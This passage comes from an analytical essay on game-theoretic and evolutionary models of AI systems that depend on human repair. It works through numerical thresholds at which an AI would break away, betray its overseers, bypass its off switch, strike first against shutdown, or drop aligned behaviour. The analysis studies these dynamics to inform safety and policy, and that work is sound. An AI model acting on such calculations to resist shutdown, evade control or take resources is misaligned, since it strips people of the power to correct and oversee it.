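If Uᵢ is the same whatever happens in region i, the agent is *indifferent* to that region and acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that produces new resources without any permanent loss of resources. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where people live and has so far obtained nothing from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent has enough spare resources to carry out a cheap lunch there, doing so won't make it worse off. The new resources may help it in other regions. They argue that the agent will therefore tend to take what it can, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. A powerful agent leaves people alone only if it values the state of their region for its own sake,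 and even then the region isn't necessarily safe.

An AI that depends on people for repairs already gets something from them, so the model's prediction about trade applies to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that an agent will trade and cooperate as long as it gains more that way than by taking resources by force or other means.

An AI can seize chips and use every one, but it can't get labour from technicians it has killed. An AI that needs repairs therefore has more reason to keep people alive than it would if they had only land and metal to offer. It may still gain more from forcing people to work than from trading with them, and it may no longer gain from trade once a robot can do the same work.

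The model simplifies by assuming that the agent always finds the best available strategy and never misjudges its own abilities. It also treats people only as part of a region's state, with no goals or strategies of their own, so they can't bargain or go on strike.

### How the threat of replacement changes the choice

An AI considering breaking away can't know whether it will succeed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the likelihood of aggression depends on how much the AI can expect from cooperation compared with what it would get from successful or failed aggression.

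In symbols, let C be the value of cooperating, S the value of breaking away successfully, F the value of trying and failing, and p the AI's chance of success. Breaking away is better for the AI when

pS + (1 − p)F > C,

which is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Cooperating with people is worth 10 to the AI as long as it stays in service. Acting alone is worth 100 if the AI manages to last without people, and 0 if it doesn't. While it cooperates, there is a chance d that people will replace it anyway, which is also worth 0. The value of cooperating is then (1 − d) × 10, and the AI does better to break away when its chance of lasting alone is greater than

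(1 − d) × 10/100.

If people never replace a cooperative AI, d is 0, and the AI would break away only if it had more than a 10% chance of lasting alone. If d is 0.6, that threshold falls to 4%. An AI with a 5% chance would cooperate in the first case and break away in the second, although it needs repairs just as much in both.

Repair dependence and shutdown power therefore have opposite effects here on the AI's incentive to break away. The need for repairs weakens it by keeping p low. The threat of replacement strengthens it by reducing what the AI can expect from cooperating, so a smaller chance of success is enough to make breaking away attractive.

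This holds only when the AI may be replaced however well it behaves, as when a company retires a model because a better one is ready. If people replaced only AIs that tried to break away, d would be 0 for an AI that cooperated, and the threat of replacement would strengthen the restraint by making success less likely or failure worse. Suppose failure is worth −20 instead of 0 because people also shut down other copies the AI cares about. With d at 0, the AI would need more than a 25% chance of success, instead of 10%, for trying to break away to make sense.

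Shulman suggests that if thoroughly safe AI isn't feasible, developers could at least build systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. Such an AI has little more to gain by acting alone. In the example, if success were worth 12 instead of 100, with failure back at 0, the AI would need more than an 83% chance of success for acting alone to be the better choice when d is 0, and more than 33% when d is 0.6. He also suggests that people make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a potentially dangerous AI gets from cooperating and what it could get from successful aggression.

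So far the AI has chosen once, between breaking away now and cooperating for good. In practice it could also wait until its chances improved. In this example, the prize is still 100, and the AI's chance of surviving alone rises from 20% today to 60% next year because more robots are coming. Breaking away today is worth 20. If we ignore anything the AI earns in the meantime, waiting is worth (1 − d) × 60, where d is now the chance that people replace it within the year. The AI waits if d is less than two-thirds and breaks away at once if d is higher.

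*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may feel some urgency to act, even if it isn't certain of success. This urgency could also help people, since an AI that acts with a 20% chance of success fails four times out of five, and its failure warns them about others like it. An AI that waits gives no such warning and has a better chance of succeeding when it acts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could in principle make an AI believe it was about to be replaced, to see whether it revealed harmful goals, but only with extreme care and in an isolated test environment.

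All these thresholds depend on how much more the AI can get alone than with people, and nobody knows that ratio for a real system. The calculation also leaves out any concern the AI has for people beyond their usefulness. If the AI cares a lot about preventing their deaths or loss of freedom, S is lower, and the AI may prefer to cooperate even when it is sure to survive alone.

### Why an AI might go on needing people

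The AI's restraint would last longer if replacing people were not worth the resources. The same person can do work as varied as reseating a fibre-optic cable and debugging software, while using about 100 watts. People also heal from minor injuries on their own, and they raise and teach their successors. The supply chain they work in already exists, and rebuilding it with robots would divert energy and materials from the AI's other goals. Meta's trouble with robots and cables suggests that this kind of work is harder to automate than it looks.

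Robots also have advantages. They need no food or sleep, and some can work near radiation that would kill a person. Training a person takes years, whereas an AI can send new instructions to a thousand robots at once. Above all, robots under the AI's control don't refuse to work, so it might prefer them even if they cost more.

For example, suppose a year of maintenance costs an AI 2 units with people and 5 with robots, and the AI values its continued operation at 100. If using people adds a 4% chance of shutdown each year, the expected loss is 4, which brings the total for people to 6 and makes robots the better choice. If people add only a 2% chance, their total is 4, and the AI does better to keep them. The choice therefore depends on how much danger the AI thinks its workers pose, as well as on their wages.

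The decision to replace human workers may not be the AI's. Companies have their own reasons to automate mines, power stations and chip plants, and they would do so gradually. The restraint argument gives an AI a reason not to kill people before machines can run without them, but no reason to oppose automation.

AI Impacts has a reply that seems better. An AI might think it could run the entire supply chain, but unless it had tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones wouldn't remove this doubt, because most people have such hands and still find some skills hard to learn.

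The doubts add up quickly over a long chain of work. If an AI is 99% sure it can do each of 100 essential steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This would be a poor gamble for an AI that was doing well out of cooperation. But it is far above the 10% threshold in the earlier illustration, so an AI that could gain ten times as much alone would take it. The calculation also assumes that every mistake is fatal, while an AI with several years' supply of working chips could get some steps wrong and try again.

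The AI could test its skills before breaking away, but people might notice. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to tell whether an AI was making semiconductors or running its own electric grid than whether it was lying about its aims. This is a good point about secret tests, but it is less reassuring if the owners of power stations and chip plants openly put AI in charge of them. Each successful installation would then test, at the owner's expense, whether AI can run one part of the supply chain.

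The owners would have much less reason to test the whole chain at once with nobody helping. A company that has automated 99% of a chip plant saves little by finding out whether the plant, its suppliers and their suppliers could all run for ten years without people. An AI might therefore remain unsure about the last few steps long after machines had taken over most of the work. AI Impacts warns that people could remove this doubt, for example by asking an AI to design self-replicating space probes to show that it could recreate itself.

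While the doubt remained, an AI would have a reason to keep some people in reserve, though perhaps not many, to restart the machines after a failure it hadn't foreseen.

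## Game models in which people can withhold repair

Only the AI made a choice in the breakaway calculation above, which represented people as a fixed chance of replacement. Real people would notice what the AI did and respond, and an AI that plans ahead would expect them to. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For example, a threat to stop repairs has no effect on an AI that expects people to back down.

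### Repair as a repeated game

Suppose that each year an AI either does the work people want or betrays them, perhaps by taking computing power for its own projects. People repair it until the first betrayal, then stop permanently.

Let R be what the AI gets in a year of cooperation, T what it gets in the year it betrays people, and P its fallback, which is what it gets in each later year without repairs. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The AI values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. This weight is low if the AI cares little about later results or expects to be gone by then whatever it does.

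Cooperating every year is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Betraying people now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose an AI earns R = 3 in each round that it and people cooperate, T = 5 in the round it betrays them, and P in every later round, when they withhold repairs. If the AI can do nothing without repairs (P = 0), it cooperates when its discount factor δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least 0.4. The threshold rises to about 0.67 at P = 2. At P = 3 the threshold is 1, so an AI that discounts the future at all does better to betray people.

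This is a textbook result about repeated games, applied to repair with invented payoffs, and not a finding about AI systems. It shows only that cooperation can last once both sides expect it. If people expect betrayal and never repair the AI, the AI has no reason to work for them, and that arrangement is also stable.

A fixed P is a simplification, because hardware fails gradually. If the AI's existing machines kept its payoff at 3 for four years after a betrayal and then all stopped, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.72, so the delayed punishment would deter only a fairly patient AI.

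The result also requires people to notice the betrayal. If they notice in any given year only with probability m, an AI can go on betraying them until they do, and the threshold becomes

(T − R) / (T − R + m(R − P)).

When P = 0, it rises from 0.4 if people always notice to 0.57 if they notice half the time and 0.87 if they notice one time in ten.

People must also be willing to stop repairing the AI, which may be hard if they rely on it. A hospital that stopped repairing the AI that schedules its operations would suffer too. If the AI expects people to give in after a year and resume cooperation, the threshold at P = 0 rises from 0.4 to 0.67. At P = 2, the AI loses at most 1 from a one-year suspension but gains 2 from betrayal, so the threat doesn't deter it however patient it is. If the AI betrays people by taking control of the technicians, they may not be free to withhold repair.

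Finally, people have to reward cooperation. A plan to scrap the AI next year however well it behaves brings δ close to 0.

### The off-switch game

Some AIs might leave their off switch alone for a reason unrelated to repairs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering some action. Let U be the action's value to the human, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot has three choices:

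1. It can bypass the human and act at once, which is worth the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, written E[U].
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce its plan and wait. A rational human who knows the value of U lets the robot proceed if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the human prevents the bad outcomes and allows the good ones. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

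Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot gains 4 by waiting. If it were 95% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5. It would still wait, but would gain only 0.5 by doing so.

That small gain can disappear if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e to the first robot and 9.5 − 10e to the second. The first robot therefore waits if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time, and the second only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a slightly different kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone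 shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

Nobody repairs the robot in this game. It defers to the human because the human knows something it doesn't. A robot that could maintain itself forever would have just as much reason to wait. If the robot needed the human's repairs every day but the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only half of E[U], and the robot would do better to bypass the switch while keeping the human alive and well.

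A robot could still have a reason to keep its off switch working if people would repair it only on that condition. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 10 and expects a 20% chance that the human will stop it by mistake, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 8. If technicians would refuse to service a robot with a disabled switch, and this would lower its payoff by more than 2, the robot does better to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a penalty for disabling the switch but leave it to later work. Unlike the value of the human's information, a penalty based on refusing repairs would shrink as the robot became able to repair itself.

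The result depends heavily on the robot's goal. A robot that cared about something other than the human's good would learn from a shutdown only that someone had stopped it. Even a robot that cared about the human's good might disable the switch if it could get the same information elsewhere and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this just by making robots as uncertain as possible, because very uncertain robots are less useful.

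### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that an AI's goals differ from people's. Their game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", of roughly equal ability. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by AIs is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

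| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. So it attacks either way. People have the same payoffs, so they attack too, and each side gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

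Salib and Goldstein think current law produces this order. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer is allowed to delete it whenever a better-behaved model is ready, and the police and courts would back the developer. Each side also has a reason to make its attack decisive, because an opponent that survives can regroup and strike back.

If an attack is worth 5,000 to the AI, it can presumably do well without people. Suppose instead that it needs them for repairs, so that defeating them is worth only 2,000. It would then prefer peace, provided people left it alone. But people's payoffs haven't changed, so they still do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. The AI will expect this and fight back as long as doing so is worth anything to it. So in this game, an AI's need for repairs doesn't prevent conflict if people have nothing to lose by switching it off. If people also needed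 the AI, so that destroying it was worth only 2,000 to them, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, though each might still attack if it expected the other to.

### How contracts are meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would be fragile. In their model, such a right makes people treat the AI better, and they lose whatever the AI gains. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if people would get 5,000 without the right, but not if they would get 3,999, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma in that case. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, especially if they saw the AI becoming more powerful, and the AI would expect this.

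The two sides also could not sign a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine formula for computing time, and if either side took what it was promised but withheld its part, a judge could make it deliver. Both sides would gain from each trade, and would lose all future trade if either attacked.

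In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking at the start. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which peaceful trade is stable but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, would help by showing that people mean to cooperate.

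They leave out discounting and write that it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that isn't always true. Suppose the AI gives each year 0.9 of the weight of the year before. With 100 trades a year, worth 300, all future trade is worth 300/(1 − 0.9) = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. With 1,000 trades a year, it is worth 30,000. So the argument needs a high volume of trade or valuable trades, as well as a long future.

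Peace also depends on there being no known last round, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Suppose both sides know that robots will take over all repairs in exactly ten years, and that the AI will gain nothing from people after that. The AI then has no reason to refrain from attacking in the tenth year. People who foresee this have reason to attack in the ninth, and the AI has reason to attack before they do. Uncertainty about when AI will be able to manage alone may therefore help keep the peace.

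Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them, because of comparative advantage. Hiring someone less skilled can make sense if one's own time is worth more elsewhere. Their example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and could maintain its own servers. Suppose that controlling a repair robot for an hour uses computing power that would have found 10 primes, while making something to pay a technician uses only enough to find 3. The AI does better to hire the technician. Comparative advantage could therefore give an AI a reason to employ people even after it became self-sufficient, which dependence on them for repair could not do alone.

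An AI loses this reason to trade with people for repairs if they use up the resource it is shortest of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could offer them other things in exchange for their work. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would use less of it by doing its own repairs and might let humans "starve in the dark". Even an AI that wants human labour might force people to work instead of trading with them.

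### Objections to giving AIs legal rights

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, describes Salib and Goldstein's paper as a notable exception in a field with almost no formal models of people facing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people). Most of the debate about the paper has focused on its proposed remedy.

Bengio told the Guardian that giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake, because eventually people would not be allowed to shut them down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes this and replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's without requiring either group to give up all its rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) examines existing law on balancing rights and on due process (the fair procedure owed to someone before they lose a right) and finds no substantive obstacle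 to an off-switch for AIs with rights.

This answers the legal side of the objection. A fair procedure might also reduce an AI's reason to break away, because shutdown would depend more on what the AI had done. But legal permission to shut an AI down is of little use if people can't reach the switch, and an AI that owned servers in several countries would be harder to stop than one running on its developer's machines.

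A more serious problem is that rights raise the AI's fallback as well as its reward.

 

The threshold for cooperation is the minimum weight the AI must give future payoffs for cooperation to last. If the payoff from mutual defection (P) is 0 and the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (T) is 5, trade that raises the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) from 3 to 4 lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. But if the AI spends its earnings on repair robots and P rises to 3.5, the threshold rises to 0.67, which is higher than the 0.4 before the AI had any rights.

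Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger. They say rights would increase the risk if an AI of roughly human ability could use them to become much more powerful, until it had little to fear from a conflict and nothing to gain from trade. None of these conditions seems far-fetched. Their main reply is that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. That reply holds only if their prisoner's dilemma describes the situation correctly. If the AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, because it needed repairs and people had reason to leave it running, rights could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

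They also propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve their own abilities without oversight, and could require them to report how they use computing power. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would amount to withholding repair on a very large scale, and it would probably hurt an AI much more than it hurt people.

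Another objection is that if cooperation benefits both sides, reputation might sustain it without law, as neighbours in small communities often settle disputes without going to court. Salib and Goldstein reply that informal rules work when the same few parties keep dealing with each other, and that most parties in an economy full of AIs would be strangers. But an AI might use the same few repair firms for years, which is closer to the case where Salib and Goldstein accept that reputation works.

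Even a peaceful bargain could leave people with little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from war, so it would prefer any split that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but it might give people barely more than 8%.

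### The hold-up problem

These games treat people as a single player, but an AI may depend on one company in particular. Economists call a similar difficulty between firms the hold-up problem. It arises when one party has to make an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and no contract can cover everything that might happen later. Once that party has invested, the other can demand better terms.

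Suppose an AI spends 60 units adapting itself to one company's chips. Running on them is worth 100 to it, and the company has promised to maintain them for 30, so the AI expects to gain 10. Once it has adapted, the company can raise the price to almost 100, because the AI gets nothing if the chips fail. At any price above 40, the AI would have done better not to adapt. If it foresees this, it may refuse to adapt, and both sides miss out on a deal that would have benefited them.

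A firm in this position usually has three ways to protect itself. It can buy the supplier, ask for guarantees such as a long fixed-price contract, or find alternatives. If a second company could take over the maintenance for 35, including the cost of switching, the first couldn't charge more than that, and the AI would still gain at least 5.

The protections an AI might seek would affect people's safety differently. A guarantee leaves the AI dependent on people and on the courts that enforce it. A second supplier weakens any one company's threat to withhold repair. Owning the supplier gives the AI control over the technicians' jobs, and perhaps over whether robots replace them. An AI with no legal way to get a guarantee has more reason to pursue the other two, including covertly. This is a reason to make enforceable promises to AIs, even without Salib and Goldstein's assumption that both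 sides would otherwise attack.

A company that controls all of an AI's upkeep can stop repairs without persuading anyone else, which makes its threat to do so more credible. It can also keep most of what the AI produces, which makes cooperation worth less to the AI. In the repeated game with T = 5 and P = 0, if the company's demands cut R from 3 to 1, the threshold for cooperation doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Competition between repair companies would push R up again, but an AI that betrayed one company could turn to another. If this raised P to 2, the threshold would be 0.67 even with R back at 3. People would do best with several companies that compete on price but all refuse to service an AI that has betrayed any of them.

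The AI could also demand better terms from the company by threatening to work badly, if the company has built a data centre around that AI and its customers can't easily switch to another.

A single controlling company also changes whom the AI has reason to please, because the AI needs that company's technicians and may need nothing from anyone else. If the company told the AI to deceive customers or spy on a rival, the AI's need for repairs would be a reason to obey.

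## A population model in which people choose which AI systems to restore

The AIs in these games predict what people will do and choose accordingly. Helpful AI systems could also become common without making such predictions, if people kept restoring them after breakdowns and neglected the rest. In a November 2026 preprint, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management worked out the conditions under which this would happen. They treat AI systems as a population that reproduces, competes and sometimes crashes.

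The paper is still a draft and seems to have no peer-reviewed version or published reply yet. Lo and Zhao say the idea and framework were theirs alone, but that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several of the mathematical results and prepare drafts, which they reviewed and edited. A reader can check the main formula with a few lines of algebra, but the longer proofs deserve more caution until other mathematicians have checked them.

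### Shared failures and targeted restoration

Each individual in the population is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances of the same lineage inherit the same tendencies. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

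Each instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. Lo and Zhao use "aligned" only to describe this behaviour and assume nothing about what an AI wants, so an aligned instance might still resist being switched off.

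Sometimes a failure hits a whole lineage at once because its instances share weights, hardware or a power supply. People then restore some of the instances, and we call this targeted restoration if they favor those that benefited them. Some plants similarly favor root bacteria that benefit them. A lineage may also be capable of self-repair, meaning it can restore some instances without human help. Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a shared failure, so self-repair would include any ability to restart after people had switched the lineage off.

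A lineage exposed to shared failures can do best when its instances don't all behave the same way. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example. In 80% of generations, only instances that complete a task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that follow a rule of conduct do. An instance that always chooses the task reproduces 80% of the time, which is the best any single instance can do. But if every instance chooses the task, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its instances choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each instance then reproduces only 68% of the time on average.

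Targeted restoration creates a similar situation. Self-directed instances multiply faster in normal times, but people are more likely to restore aligned instances after a shared failure, so a lineage that includes some aligned instances is more likely to survive one.

### The formula for the aligned share

Lo and Zhao use these symbols:

- p is the chance of a shared failure in any one AI generation.
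- m is the number of offspring a self-directed instance has in a normal generation.
- c is the cost of alignment, as a fraction of those offspring. An aligned instance has m(1 − c).
- s is targeting accuracy. After a failure, people restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people restore instances at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
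- hH is human restoration capacity, the number of offspring an instance gets if people restore it after a failure.
- hA is self-repair capacity, the number of offspring every instance has after a failure without human help.
- f is the aligned share, the fraction of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

In a normal generation, the lineage's size is multiplied by m(1 − fc). In a generation with a failure, it is multiplied by hA + hH(1 − s + rf). Since these multiplications compound, the lineage that eventually outnumbers the others is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

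p log[hA + hH(1 − s + rf)] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

When s is above one half, setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the aligned share that selection favours:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

The first term, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance. It is higher when failures are common and lower when alignment is burdensome. The second term covers the self-directed instances that people restore by mistake. They get the protection without the burden of alignment, so each mistake makes alignment less worthwhile. The third term covers self-repair, which replaces the help that alignment would have brought. It depends on self-repair capacity relative to human capacity. The normal growth rate m drops out, so fast-growing and slow-growing lineages have the same reason to be aligned.

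The formula also explains why an AI population's need for people isn't enough, though Butler thought it would be. Suppose aligned systems make people so much healthier and richer that they can restore twice as many instances of every lineage. A lineage that contributed nothing gets the same extra help as the lineages that gave up offspring to provide it, so it still grows faster. If people restore instances at random, aligned and self-directed instances do equally well after a failure, but the aligned ones have fewer offspring in every normal generation. Selection then eliminates alignment, no matter how much good it does or how badly the AI systems need people.

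The company that runs a model usually decides whether to restore it, and that company may care more about revenue than about public benefit. If revenue were unrelated to public benefit, s would be close to one half. A company may also be unable to choose between instances, because one software patch can fix every copy of a model. The formula still works if people restore each lineage in proportion to how many of its instances are aligned. If they restored any lineage that met a minimum standard, selection would tend to favour lineages that only just met it.

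### A worked case

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of AI generations (p = 0.02) and alignment reduces an instance's offspring by 10% (c = 0.10). With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the favoured share of aligned instances is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20.

A comparison of three lineages over 50 generations with one failure shows why. The fully self-directed lineage dies out in the failure. The fully aligned lineage survives, but it loses 10% in each of the 49 normal generations. The lineage with an aligned share of 0.20 loses 80% of its potential restoration in the failure, but only 2% in each normal generation. It ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned one.

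The table gives the aligned share for other values of targeting accuracy and self-repair, calculated from the formula. The columns give self-repair capacity as a percentage of human capacity.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect targeting, the aligned share reaches zero when self-repair capacity is about 0.20 of human capacity. A lineage with that much self-repair could still be very far from self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. With no self-repair, selection favours some alignment only if people target with an accuracy above about 0.855.

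Rewards in normal times can greatly raise the aligned share. Suppose people also give aligned instances extra computing power or money, worth 5% of their normal offspring, and never reward a self-directed one by mistake. With no self-repair, the aligned share doubles to 0.40. With an 8% reward, the share reaches 1, although the reward still doesn't cover the whole 10% cost. More generally, Lo and Zhao show that full alignment is best for the lineage whenever r times the reward is at least c. So regular rewards for good work may be a stronger incentive than the prospect of rescue after a rare disaster.

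These results assume that the instances of a lineage act independently. Copies of one model given similar instructions may well behave alike, and then the lineage can't hedge. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case in which all instances do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the worked case, with no self-repair, full alignment would require a targeting accuracy above about 99.4%. With perfect targeting, self-repair equal to only 0.6% of human capacity would be enough to eliminate full alignment.

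The answer also depends on how long an AI generation lasts, because p and c are both measured per generation. If training cycles took a quarter as long and failures stayed equally common per year, p would fall to about 0.005. With c still at 0.10, the best possible share without other rewards would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. Nobody knows the value of p, and Lo and Zhao say they have no record of past events that fit their definition of a shared failure.

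### How the dependence erodes

In the table, alignment declines gradually as self-repair improves, because the lineage gets better self-repair without giving anything up. If it has to give something up for the improvement, it may drop alignment all at once.

In the worked case with perfect targeting and hH equal to 1, an aligned instance gives up 0.10 of its normal offspring and gains 1 after a failure, a return of 10 for each unit given up. If the lineage could instead invest in self-repair, the best choice would depend on whether that investment returns more than 10 per unit. Below 10, the best lineage has an aligned share of 0.20 and invests nothing, while above 10 it has no aligned instances and invests 2% of what it earns.

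Its spending on protection is the same in both cases, since 20% of instances giving up 10% each also comes to 2%. But people lose the whole service as soon as self-repair becomes even slightly better as an investment. The general threshold is rhH/c, so the switch to self-repair happens at a lower return when targeting is less accurate. At 90% accuracy, the threshold falls from 10 to 8.

Growth of the AI population can have a similar effect even if the technology never improves. Suppose people can provide 1,000 units of restoration in total after a failure, and self-repair provides 0.01 units per instance. With 1,000 AI instances, each one that people restore gets 1 unit from them, self-repair provides 1% as much, and the aligned share is 0.19. With 10,000 instances, each one that people restore gets only 0.1 units from them, and the aligned share is 0.10. The aligned share reaches zero at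 about 20,400 instances.

Whether alignment then stays at zero depends on whether the AI population can go on growing alone. Lo and Zhao show that it can if

p log hA + (1 − p) log m > 0.

This doesn't require good self-repair. With p at 0.02 and hA at 0.01, each failure destroys 99% of a lineage that gets no human help, but the lineage grows in the long run if it expands by more than about 10% in each generation without a failure. If it can't grow without human help, failures keep cutting the population back to a size at which that help matters, and alignment may return.

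Dilution applies most naturally to physical repair, because a technician replacing one chip can't replace another at the same time. It applies less to software, where one patch can serve a million copies as easily as a thousand.

Dependence can also stop producing alignment when people stop checking which AI systems were helpful. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check before they restore a system and those who restore at random. Checking takes time and money, but everyone may benefit from the better AI behaviour that results. If the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check always do better than those who do, and checking dies out. Targeting accuracy then falls towards one half and alignment disappears, even if the AI systems still can't repair themselves.

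In the worked case with no self-repair, selection favours any alignment only if at least 71% of people are checkers who never make a mistake. Suppose checkers receive a private benefit that makes checking worthwhile once the aligned share reaches 10%. Checking then spreads to everyone if more than about 83% of people already do it, and otherwise dies out. This threshold falls as AI becomes more important in people's lives, but never below 71%.

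Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait that spreads through differences in population growth. That seems the least realistic part of their account, because people can copy each other, change their minds or pay somebody else to check. A tax-funded regulator could spread the cost of checking among everyone who benefits. The model doesn't include such a body, but in their conclusion Lo and Zhao call for institutions that can do this work.

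### Whether people survive

Selection might favour some alignment but less than people need. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human growth rate is

γH + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γH is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. Economists call this a reduced-form equation. Lo and Zhao assume that an AI which spends all its earnings on its own growth harms people, and they don't derive the harm from any account of how AI would use land, energy or jobs.

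If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share of at least β₋/(β₊ + β₋). This is one third when aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, but the share in the worked case is at most 0.20. So if the AI population can grow alone, and faster than the human one, people eventually die out even while up to one in five AI instances still provides them with a service. If the good were nine times the harm, people would need a share of only 0.10. Even then, with perfect targeting, self-repair would have to stay below about 10% of human capacity, although selection would still favour some alignment until it reached 20%.

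In this model, an AI lineage that can't repair itself can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer AI systems, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population does less harm to people, and the human population recovers. In one simulation with 80% targeting accuracy, people needed an aligned share of 0.32, but selection favoured only 0.20. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and the AI population began to grow again.

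This is fairly weak protection. The proof rules out a human population that shrinks towards zero forever, but not one that falls very low. In the simulations, neither population can reach exactly zero, so a fall to a few dozen people would still leave room for recovery. The proof also limits how much harm AI can do in one generation, which excludes a sudden massacre. However, the model understates how much AI depends on people today, because its AI runs perfectly well without them until the next shared failure. With p at 0.02 and 50 AI generations in a human one, a whole human generation has a 36% chance of passing without a failure. A real AI that lost its power supply would stop much sooner.

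When the AI population can grow without people, the outcome may depend on luck. More people can provide more restoration, which favours more alignment, which helps the human population grow, but the same process can also run in reverse as the human population shrinks. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times with different random sequences of failures. At the start, self-repair was too large relative to human restoration capacity for selection to favour the alignment share of 0.32 that people needed. The human population had to grow enough to bring self-repair below about 17% of that capacity before the growing number of AI systems did too much harm.

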